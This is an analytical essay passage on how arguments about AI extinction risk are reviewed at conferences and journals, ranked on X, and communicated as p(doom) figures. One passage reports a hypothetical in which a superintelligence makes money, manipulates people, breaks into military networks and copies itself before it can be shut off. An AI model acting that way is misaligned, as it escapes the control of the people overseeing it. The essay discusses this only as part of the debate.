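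ICML asks reviewers to judge whether a paper takes a clear position, supports it, shows that it matters and is likely to start a constructive discussion. Reviewers also assess the writing, the use of earlier literature, the practical steps the author recommends and the treatment of opposing views. They do not have to agree with the position. Every paper must include a section called "Alternative Views" that responds to at least one credible opposing view. This rule makes the second of the four criteria, answering the other side's strongest arguments, a requirement, although authors choose which views to answer.

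ICML also expects a position to be falsifiable. The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone fits this requirement poorly, because the only direct test is to build one. An author would do better to defend a narrower claim that an experiment could provide evidence against, such as that current training methods cannot reliably give a model the goals its developers want.

ICML's suggested topics include copyright, privacy, regulation and research ethics, but not extinction. The list is open, though, and the track accepts papers on what AI safety should be about. According to dblp's *42nd ICML 2025*, one talk at the conference argued that AI safety should put the future of work first. The track can also accept papers that make claims about systems nobody has built. One in ICML's *2026 position papers* argued that open-ended intelligence depends on being able to recognise which tasks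 will lead to further progress. It expressed "interestingness" as a mathematical quantity, which gave reviewers something to check, but few arguments about extinction have been put in that form.

In 2025, the first NeurIPS position paper track received nearly 700 papers and accepted 40, about 8 per cent of the 496 considered after withdrawals and early rejections. ICML's main track, which excludes position papers, accepted 27 per cent in 2026 (6,552 of 24,661). The NeurIPS organisers had decided to give a few papers a lot of attention, so they turned down some that reviewers had scored highly. They later acknowledged complaints that this limited the range of views, and recommended a higher acceptance rate.

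Reviewing also had practical problems. More reviewers than expected failed to finish or stopped answering messages, so the organisers had to find emergency replacements to get three reviews for every paper, and they missed their own deadline. They had also replaced the usual written reply to reviewers with a survey of authors, partly because research suggested that such replies can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. Authors could still report misconduct and say how they would revise the paper, but they had no regular way to show that a reviewer had misread them.

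NeurIPS published this account on 2 October 2025 and encouraged authors with good reviews to try "other venues and platforms". Four weeks later, arXiv changed its rule. It now treats acceptance as evidence of quality, which does not fit well with NeurIPS's explanation that it rejected good papers for lack of space.

The NeurIPS organisers invited a wider range of topics for 2026 and put more weight on how well authors argue (NeurIPS, 2026). They also recruited area chairs from a range of disciplines to supervise reviewers and recommend which papers to accept. The call for papers allows many kinds of evidence, including pure reasoning, but requires authors to ground claims about machine-learning systems in technical research. It also states that the urgency of a position does not excuse a weak argument for it. NeurIPS encourages a section on opposing views, while ICML requires one.

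NeurIPS (2026) requires people to write their papers themselves and allows AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. In explaining the rule, it called AI-written papers an acute risk to peer review. Reviewers must also promise not to write their reviews with AI.

Conference review takes months. NeurIPS set its 2026 submission deadline for 6 May, released reviews on 22 July, gave authors a week to discuss them and scheduled decisions for 24 September, 20 weeks after submission. ICML's deadline was 28 January for a conference in July. Authors whose papers are accepted then present them to machine-learning researchers, many of whom do not read the Alignment Forum.

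### Judging an argument about a system nobody has built

Reviewers of machine-learning papers mostly look for a new method or measurement. ICLR, another large conference in the field, asks them whether a paper contributes new knowledge of value to the community. If a paper reports that a training method makes a model more honest, a reviewer can examine the test, the comparison and the size of the effect. An argument like Flint's has none of these. A reviewer may then judge it by whether they personally find superintelligence plausible, which is the point in dispute. Two competent reviewers can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either finding a flaw.

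Philosophy and ethics journals are better prepared to review arguments about existential risk from AI, because their referees evaluate arguments professionally. These referees can check definitions, logic and the use of evidence without knowing when or whether superintelligence will arrive. An editor screens each paper and sends those that deserve review to specialists, often without the author's name. A decision can take many months, and most readers are other philosophers.

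Definitions need attention because writers often blur them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was warning of the danger, and Aidan Gomez, who called it a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction. That definition is clear, but it leaves out a future in which people survive and permanently lose control of their affairs. Showing that AI would not exterminate humanity would therefore answer only part of the worry.

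For logic, the best example is a 2022 article by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon in the philosophy journal *Ratio*. A standard argument for the danger combines two claims, that AI may become more intelligent than people and that a system with any level of intelligence can have any goal. Müller and Cannon argued that the first claim needs a broad notion of general intelligence, while the second is plausible only if intelligence means the narrower skill of reaching whatever goal a system has. If they are right, the two claims cannot be combined to show that AI is dangerous. A defender might reply that the narrow kind is dangerous enough on its own, and a referee can follow the whole dispute from the text alone.

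A referee could, for example, check the evidence for Flint's second premise. The history of sudden shifts in power includes conquests and the destruction of whole societies, but no case of human extinction. The referee could ask whether "existential danger" means the same thing in that premise as in the conclusion, and which historical cases the author left out.

### The sceptical case in academic writing

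Swoboda and colleagues write that critics of the focus on existential risk appear often in interviews, opinion pieces and blogs, but that hardly any scholarly work develops the sceptical case rigorously. They name Müller and Cannon's article as an exception. They do not report a systematic search of the literature, so their claim is an informed impression. One of them also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

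The contrast is probably real but smaller than it sounds. For the main routes by which AI might cause extinction, Swoboda and colleagues cite two books, two arXiv preprints and only one journal article, so much of the case for the danger has also developed outside journals. Several of the popular critics are also academics. Melanie Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, and the philosopher David Thorstad set out his objections on his own blog. These critics may feel that whoever makes a speculative claim has to prove it, and so see no need for a systematic rebuttal. As a result, nobody has tested the critics' arguments very hard either.

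Swoboda and colleagues took three arguments from the press and rewrote each as numbered premises and a conclusion. The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is causing now. In their version, such talk attracts hype and investment, gives technology executives a dominant role in policy discussions, lets companies steer attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist. For each of these four effects, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts from present harms.

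They mostly doubt the sceptics' arguments. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both that rise and the fear about AI. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that politicians neglect present harms. They concede that some trade-offs could occur, such as between cleaning biased data and preparing for more advanced systems.

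This shows that the critics have not proved their case, but not that they are wrong. The critics would be right if even one of the four effects were real. Swoboda and colleagues also rely heavily on a blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that searches for AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had held steady or grown. But interest in present harms could have grown and still be lower than it would have been without talk of extinction.

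The second argument is that AI can destroy humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or poor regulation, so working on those is enough and there is little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues question whether every route to catastrophe involves a failing, since separate teams might each publish something harmless that becomes dangerous when others combine it. A defender can call that a collective failing too, but on such a broad definition every technological accident comes from human failing, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. Researchers would have to study catastrophic scenarios to find out which failings matter, and the argument was supposed to make that study unnecessary. This reply succeeds, and newspaper columns rarely have space to reach a result like it.

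The third argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous system. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised simply not building one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive, because it would depend on them for energy, chips and construction until machines ran the entire economy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone switched it off. They think refusing to build it is a better hope, but only if people recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and no leading lab joined the pause proposed in 2023.

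Swoboda and colleagues' answer to Richards and colleagues is incomplete. Money and persuasion are ways of getting people to do things, so a system that relied on them would still need people. To meet the objection, they would have to explain how a superintelligence could replace human labour in mines, power stations and chip factories, and how long that would take. Their point about the pause is also limited, because one refusal in 2023 is weak evidence of what companies would do if they were frightened themselves.

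Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" did much to fill the gap in April 2025, but it is a long essay, not a journal article. ICML gave a prominent sceptic a large technical audience in 2026 by making Narayanan one of its six invited speakers, though invited talks are not reviewed as papers are. A good deal of the literature reaches readers through arXiv, including a 2023 survey called *AI Risk Skepticism*, from which Swoboda and colleagues took their name for the position. If a computer scientist wrote a similar survey now, arXiv would require a journal or conference to accept it first, which may make the literature harder to keep track of.

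### A proposed code for alignment research

The public hears conceptual arguments, but people also cite research on existing models, for example to claim that a training method has made a model safe. In July 2026 Navaie proposed the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment, a set of eight principles for such research. Navaie applied them to eight influential papers, scoring each paper 0 where a practice was absent, 1 where it was partly present and 2 where the paper met the standard. The averages below combine the scores Navaie published for four groups of papers.

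| Principle | What researchers would have to do | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register plans in advance and release code, data and models, or explain what they are withholding and why | 0.63 |
| Full reporting | Publish failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest | 0 |
| Proportionate claims | Match the strength of each claim to the evidence | 1.00 |
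| Independent verification | Have outsiders try to reproduce or break major safety claims | 0.63 |
| Care of materials | Keep data and models in permanent, documented versions | 0.38 |
| Organised scepticism | Attack the work systematically and publish what happens | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty | Keep a record of assumptions, unknowns and remaining risks | 0 |
| Decision relevance | Say what a result does and does not imply for people making decisions | 1.00 |

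The scores are rough. Navaie chose the papers to illustrate different areas, and a second person scored only three of them, agreeing on 83 per cent of 24 scores. Also, the eighth principle as stated in the code is that researchers should appoint devil's advocates and label speculation, but in the scoring guide it is about advice to decision-makers.

Navaie makes a more serious slip in interpreting the scores, writing that independent verification and the recording of uncertainty both score near zero in every group. That is true of uncertainty, but verification scores zero only for the two papers on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and between 0.75 and 1 elsewhere. The other principle that scores zero in every group is full reporting. A journal or funder that followed the text would put money into verification, even though full reporting scores worse overall.

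In Navaie's separate pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an outside check of its main claim, and only one released enough material to count as transparent. Four reported how a system performs in the worst case or under attack, and all four were about red-teaming or robustness, where that is the subject of the research. Looking for the worst case seems to be customary in certain specialities, not across alignment research.

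The code sets lighter requirements for early conceptual papers, which need only label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Claims used to justify releasing a system or making policy must meet all eight principles, unless the authors document that full disclosure would be dangerous. A committee with outside members would decide such cases, sign a public record and set a date to review each decision. This procedure is better than the deletion of the Roko's basilisk post because people could challenge its decisions.

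An argument like Flint's is hard to classify under this scheme. It is conceptual, so it gets the light treatment, but a politician might use it to justify a moratorium, which would call for all eight requirements. Several of them would make little sense, since nobody can replicate a premise about prudence. The code also calls for the harshest scrutiny of claims that a system is safe. That is sensible for engineers about to release one, but in a public debate, a skeptic could fairly ask for equally hard tests of claims that a system is dangerous.

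Navaie proposes the code but does not claim to have shown that it improves research. The planned tests have four stages, and only in the last would a journal, funder or laboratory adopt the code for a group of projects and compare the results. Navaie expects companies to hold back from adopting it, because the only laboratory to invite hostile checks would lose time to its competitors. Conferences could remove that disadvantage by requiring the checks of everyone. Funders could set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets to pay outsiders to attack important claims, and regulators could write the requirements into their own codes.

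### Slow review against open criticism

The eight papers Navaie scored give a little evidence on whether alignment researchers who publish outside journals and conferences escape scrutiny or only delay it. At least three came out without journal or conference review: OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and Anthropic's papers on training a model with written principles and on the inner workings of language models. The paper on inner workings scored 5 out of 16, the same as a paper on resisting attacks that ICLR reviewed and published in 2018. Two papers cannot settle the question, but formal review evidently does not guarantee the checks Navaie is looking for.

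Formal review, when it works, guarantees that someone reads the paper. A conference assigns reviewers, whereas a difficult forum post by an unknown author may attract no competent criticism at all. NeurIPS's trouble with reviewers in 2025 shows that the assignment can fail, but the organisers noticed and found replacements. Reviewers who do not know the author's name also cannot defer to a reputation or penalise the lack of one, which matters most to the outsiders whom weighted voting may put at a disadvantage.

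Forums show disagreement better than academic outlets do, because readers can find an objection directly below a post and judge both. A position paper includes only the objections its author chose to answer. Conferences and journals could narrow this gap by publishing critical reports next to the paper, as Navaie's sixth principle recommends.

The complaint about delay is strongest for experiments on current models, which may be out of date before a journal publishes them. It is much weaker for conceptual arguments. Flint's four steps, for example, were the same in 2026 as in 2021, so a year of review by a hostile referee would have done them very little harm.

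## How feed ranking decides which warnings people see

Nobody has to approve a warning about AI before it appears on X (formerly Twitter), but software determines who sees it. X opens by default on a feed called "For You", which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers and orders them separately for each user. A second feed, "Following", shows only posts from accounts the user has chosen. The software ranks posts in For You by the user's predicted reaction, whether a post links to a philosophy paper that spent a year in review or is a single sentence typed on a phone.

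### From candidate posts to a finished feed

X published code for this system in January 2026 and expanded it in May and August. PPC Land (2026) traced the January version step by step. The software first loads the user's likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two components. One holds recent posts from followed accounts, and the other searches the rest of X by converting the user and the posts into lists of numbers and picking posts whose numbers are close to the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from muted accounts or containing muted words.

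A model adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, then assesses each remaining post. In the January version it predicts the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, following its author or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight for that action and adds up the results:

score = P(like) × weight(like) + P(reply) × weight(reply) + … + P(report) × weight(report)

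Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones, so a post loses points if the user seems likely to report it. The software then lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from strangers. It sorts the posts by score, takes the top ones and finally checks them for spam, violence and deleted posts.

By August the model was making about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI. For each new feed request, the software started with a few thousand candidate posts, kept 50 and showed 35. The model scores each post independently, so the ranking doesn't deliberately place a warning next to the best answer to it. Two later steps may even separate them, because one penalises posts that are too similar and the other keeps only the highest-scoring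 post from each conversation.

The January release left out the weights, the trained model and its training data. Without the weights, nobody could tell whether a reply counted for more than a like, or by how much. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, wrote in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that readers could find explicit references to Musk's posts and to political parties in older versions of the code. Any such preference would now be inside the model, which learned from past reactions. Wiedemann also argued that learning from reactions favours right-wing populists because they provoke so many. He may be right, but he inferred this from how people behave on X, and the published code could not confirm it.

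In May, xAI's *X algorithm* (2026) added a trained model and a program for running the search and ranking stages together. X released the weights in August, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers would exploit them. An author whose warning reached few people therefore cannot fully check whether one of these systems was responsible, although X has begun letting some users see the labels on their accounts and posts. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, as readers pointed out in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

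### What the weights reward

Twitter first published the weights in its feed-ranking formula in 2023. Narayanan, the co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", wrote at the time for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major social media platform had released such a formula before. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the same figures for likes and replies and traces them to the company's machine-learning code. These weights are no longer current, but they show how the formula works.

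Suppose two people post about the danger of superintelligence, one carefully and the other in alarming terms. The model predicts that a certain user has a 5 per cent chance of liking the careful post and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. For the alarming post, the chances are 4 per cent and 2 per cent. The 2023 weights are 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so the careful post scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.052, and the alarming post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.29. The alarming post ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it.

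The table repeats the calculation with the August 2026 weights given in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. By then the weight of a reply had fallen to 5, but X added 15 for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other.

| Weights | Careful post | Alarming post | Alarming ÷ careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | 0.052 | 0.29 | 5.6 |
| August 2026 (like 0.5, reply 5) | 0.035 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
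| August 2026, mutual followers (like 0.5, reply 20) | 0.065 | 0.42 | 6.5 |

The probabilities are invented, and a score 5.6 times as high does not bring 5.6 times as many readers. Narayanan gave the example of paying subscribers, whose posts' scores Twitter multiplied by two to four in 2023. Those posts' reach could have grown by more or less than that, because each new reader's reaction affects what the software does next. Only Twitter could have measured how much their reach changed.

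The ranking formula gives a reply that insults the author the same credit as one that agrees. A sceptic who replies to predictions of doom to rebut them is therefore likely to see more of them. Someone who finds a warning persuasive but closes the app without responding leaves a much weaker signal.

In August, a predicted tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who follows the releases with an AI model's help. With the ordinary August weights, the alarming post leads by 0.085, but it would lose that lead if the user were 0.2 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on it than on the careful post. A frightening claim about AI could therefore rank higher if it makes people argue, or lower if it makes them tap "not interested".

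Reading time is the other complication. Each second that the model expects a user to spend on a post adds 0.004 to its score. If that figure is taken literally, ten extra seconds would add 0.04, more than the careful post gets from likes and replies combined. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against this reading, since the model may rescale its time predictions first. Still, the effect of reading time is a reason not to conclude from the reply weight alone that X always favours alarm over care.

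The treatment of corrections is a clearer problem. In the August code, replies and reposts lose a quarter of their score even when they come from an account the user follows. By December, according to Mick, For You showed posts from accounts a user did not follow only if they were original posts. A critic who replies to a popular warning to point out an error will therefore reach mainly the people who open the conversation. To reach strangers, the critic has to write a separate post, which many people who saw the warning will never see.

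To discourage posts that push people to reply, share or click, X began labelling them in November. According to X's description, a labelled post gets no points for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this rule is active. Even if it is, a researcher who announces a resignation and warns of extinction has not asked anyone to reply, so the label would probably not apply. Another label keeps posts that insult people out of strangers' For You feeds, which gives authors some reason to attack a position instead of the person who holds it.

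### What audits and experiments have found

Researchers can observe what the ranking does without knowing its weights. They usually look for amplification, the extra exposure a kind of post gets from the ranking compared with a chronological feed. On X, they compare the For You feed with the Following feed. For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a difference between the feeds may come from those posts as much as from the order.

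In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Twitter. They also checked whether users got what they said they wanted, which almost no earlier study had done. The ranking favoured emotional and hostile posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that those political posts tended to leave users angry or sad.

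For a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and used a browser extension to collect both of each user's feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to reach their For You feed than posts that matched them. Replies seem to be the main reason. They made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to Assodigitale's *X amplifica i post che suscitano rabbia* (2026), but the ranking appeared to give them more weight than likes or reposts.

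If the same pattern holds for AI, someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd will see a lot of it, and someone who is frightened will see a lot of mockery. Both would often see their opponents' views, but in the posts most likely to provoke them, and an opponent's strongest argument is often not very provoking. The study did not test this, and it was not designed to establish causes. Its participants joined in September and October 2024, so it also describes an older version of the ranking.

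Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that angry replies had caused people to see more ragebait, but said this was no longer true. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as saying that in July X gave its reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside X can verify the fall. The boost in the published code is also smaller than "15x" suggests, because it adds 15 to a weight of 5, making the weight four times as large. An angry reply to a stranger's post still earned the full 5 points, so if ragebait did decline, it was because friends' posts pushed it down the feed.

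In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) created 1,120 accounts on X instead of relying on volunteers. A language model operated each account according to a fixed description of a person. The researchers wrote 14 descriptions, with political views taken from survey research, and used each description for 80 accounts. They varied the age, gender or location that some accounts presented to X but kept the behaviour the same, to see how X responded to that detail. From 5 to 28 November 2024, the accounts browsed both feeds and were shown more than 200,000 posts in total.

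The For You feed amplified toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts. The accounts could like posts, follow authors and open replies but could not write replies, so the amplification did not depend on each account getting into arguments. The model had probably learned from other people's behaviour what tends to hold attention, and applied this to newcomers as well. Never replying to provocation may therefore not be enough to keep a person's feed calm.

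Stray and colleagues tested whether a different ranking would do better. They ran a competition for new designs, chose three entries and added two of their own. A total of 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Each person got one of the five new rankings or, in the control group, the platform's usual one. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and reasoning. A second did this and also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third favoured posts that defied political stereotypes, a fourth favoured posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and the fifth added articles from 95 credible news organisations.

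Taken together, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. When people rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100, the gap between their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. The effect is small, but American hostility had grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. People spent 0.32 minutes more a day on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, so a calmer feed does not necessarily drive users away. However, participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

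The effect could be larger if a company adopted such a ranking. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones, and people writing posts had no reason to change how they wrote. However, earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored chronological feeds, had found no effect on polarization.

The discouraging result on news knowledge matters more for the debate about AI. The new rankings together had no effect on what people knew about the news, even though one of them added news articles. Reducing hostility may make people more willing to listen, but it does not seem to teach them much, and outsiders need knowledge as well as patience to judge a claim about superintelligence.

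None of these studies isolates posts about AI risk. Most of the data come from the months around an American presidential election, when arguments about parties probably dominated the feeds. Epstein and colleagues have already collected the For You and Following feeds of the same people for two months, so researchers could fill the gap by picking out the posts about AI, having readers rate how alarming and how well argued they are, and comparing how often each kind appears in the two feeds. Until someone does, it is a reasonable guess that X amplifies angry posts about AI risk, and a weaker guess that it amplifies frightening ones.

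### Jacob Coxon's resignation post

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His full argument, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, not that it was fake. He said researchers who see the danger continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

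Hubinger publicly supported him the next day. Along with the estimate of more than 10 per cent, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and Mint later put the figure above 125 million. Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. When Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment research, resigned in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about 1 million views and 5,000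 reposts in 48 hours. On these figures, Coxon's post got at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's, although the counts cover different lengths of time.

Someone who sees a post three times can add three views, and a user who scrolls past Coxon's first sentence may count the same as one who studies the whole argument. Most importantly, views don't measure agreement. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he writes that more than 100 million accounts on X show that people now accept talk of extinction. Some of those views came from people who thought Coxon was wrong, and because the ranking gives weight to replies, their objections could have helped his post spread.

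The comparison also leaves out warnings that hardly anyone saw. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements since 2023, but they are notable because they attracted attention. Other employees may have posted similar warnings to a few hundred followers. Without knowing how many did, nobody can say how unusual Coxon's message was apart from its reach.

### Why this warning spread

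A change in X's feed ranking may explain why Coxon's post did so much better than the other two. In July, two months before he posted, X raised the weight on replies between mutual followers. A resignation would draw replies from colleagues who are mutual followers of the author, which could have given his post a fast start among people working on AI. The existence of ranking cannot explain the difference, because all three posts were ranked. Nor can a general preference for alarm, because Sharma's warning that the world was in peril was at least as alarming as Leike's complaint about products and got about a sixth as many views.

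Chance may also have played a part at this stage. In the December version of the code, a new post from a smaller account can be shown to strangers as a trial during its first two hours or 200 views, and early likes help decide which posts are chosen. The 1st and 32nd likes each open another way for the post to reach strangers. If similar thresholds existed in September, two equally good posts could have reached audiences of very different sizes because a few people happened to be online when one of them appeared.

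Confirmation by insiders sets Coxon's case apart more clearly. A reader might dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled, but that is harder when the person in charge of the company's alignment research says the employee is right. Yet insiders had already spoken together in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg thinks the letter had less political effect than Coxon's post. So the number and rank of the insiders cannot be the whole explanation. Hubinger's plain statement that AI could kill everyone may have mattered more than the letter because the letter's request was cautious.

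Lichtenberg gives most weight to public anger about data centres. When Leike resigned, hardly any pollster was tracking opposition to them. Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. In Lichtenberg's account, Coxon's warning reached people who already distrusted the industry.

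The order of the three posts does not fit this explanation well. If anger about data centres drove attention to resignations, Sharma's post in February 2026 should have done better than Leike's in May 2024, but it did much worse, at least in its first two days. Anger may matter only above some level, but three posts are too few to test that. The polls also measure American opinion, while people anywhere can view a post on X. And someone who objects to a higher electricity bill has no obvious reason to believe that AI will cause extinction. A better test would compare how much attention the post got in places with and without a local dispute over a data centre.

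Lichtenberg also considers what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a belief, true or false, more plausible because they hear it more often, and some of them then repeat it. The idea describes well how a post can keep spreading once many people are discussing it, but it does not explain why the spread began with Coxon. It is also easy to apply after the fact, since almost any popular claim has been repeated many times. To show that a cascade took place, researchers would need evidence that people became more convinced after hearing the warning again without new reasons.

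A related idea, the information cascade, shows how little evidence a large crowd's agreement can rest on. Suppose each person privately examines a claim and reaches the right answer two times in three. They announce their verdicts in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If the first two people both say the claim is true, the odds in its favour are four to one. A third person who privately concludes that it is false should halve those odds to two to one. Those odds still favour the claim, so the third person should also announce that it is true. Everyone after that is in the same position. A thousand people may endorse the claim on the evidence of the first two, who will both be wrong one time in nine if the claim is false.

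On X, people who repost a warning because many others have done so add little evidence that it is correct. Support from Hubinger, Marks and Benton adds more, because they work on the problem and can draw on what they have seen themselves. But they worked at the same company as Coxon, and probably saw many of the same results and discussed them with the same colleagues. Their support is strong evidence that Coxon accurately described the views of Anthropic's safety researchers, but weaker evidence that those views are correct, because four colleagues with the same information can all make the same mistake.

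## How the risk is worded for the public and how people respond

Most people who read Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent had never seen a p(doom) before, although safety researchers had exchanged such numbers for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists other estimates that are as high or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect magazine.

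### What a 10 per cent chance of doom can mean

A p(doom) is usually a personal estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who says 10 per cent thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The estimate doesn't come from counting cases, so a colleague who has read the same papers may say 1 per cent or 50 per cent without having miscalculated.

A p(doom) figure can also express deep uncertainty. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that alignment will prove manageable, with no danger of extinction, and a 20 per cent chance that it will prove very hard, with a 50 per cent chance of extinction. The researcher's p(doom) is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 per cent. This is an average of the two cases, and learning which one is true would move the estimate to zero or 50 per cent.

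Other forecasts are conditional. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. He did not say how likely anyone is to build it. Conditional and unconditional figures can differ widely. Someone who sees a 20 per cent chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it does, has an unconditional figure of at least 10 per cent, and a journalist could accurately quote either the conditional or the unconditional figure.

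People outside the field tend to interpret a stated probability of AI catastrophe as an engineering failure rate. An Axios article, for example, describes an imaginary announcement before take-off in which Boeing's head of safety says that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. Engineers can estimate an aircraft's failure rate from tests and past flights, so different engineers should get similar answers, and one more flight will hardly change their estimates. There is no such record of past superintelligences from which to estimate the risk from AI.

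Axios explains that inside a lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that uncertainty is not a reason to worry less. If a plane's engineers had no test results and would themselves bet on a crash at one in ten, a sensible passenger would still get off. The uncertainty matters more for how far a stranger should trust the figure and for what to do next, since research might settle a question that nobody has yet studied enough. A speaker who wants to be understood can name the event, the period and any condition, and say what evidence would change the number. Hubinger named the event and the period, which is more than many people who quote a p(doom) do.

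### Whether to say "extinction"

People who believe the danger is real disagree about whether to tell the public so directly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose the bluntest possible title for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, gives four reasons against talking about job losses or deepfakes instead:

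- Listeners notice when someone argues from a worry that isn't their main one, and they stop trusting that person.
- Concealment is unnecessary, because officials respond better to direct talk.
- Measures against deepfakes, or even against terrorists who use AI, would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

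The evidence for the second reason is mostly personal. Soares has spoken to elected officials since mid-2023. At one dinner, people "concerned about AI" raised the danger of terrorists using it, and an elected official replied that he was far more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps within three years. The supplement also quotes praise for the book from former national security officials, including the retired general Jack Shanahan, who doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but still wanted precautions. These examples show that plain speech does not always end a conversation in Washington, but they can't show that it works better than the alternative, because officials who found the subject absurd were less likely to attend such a dinner or endorse the book.

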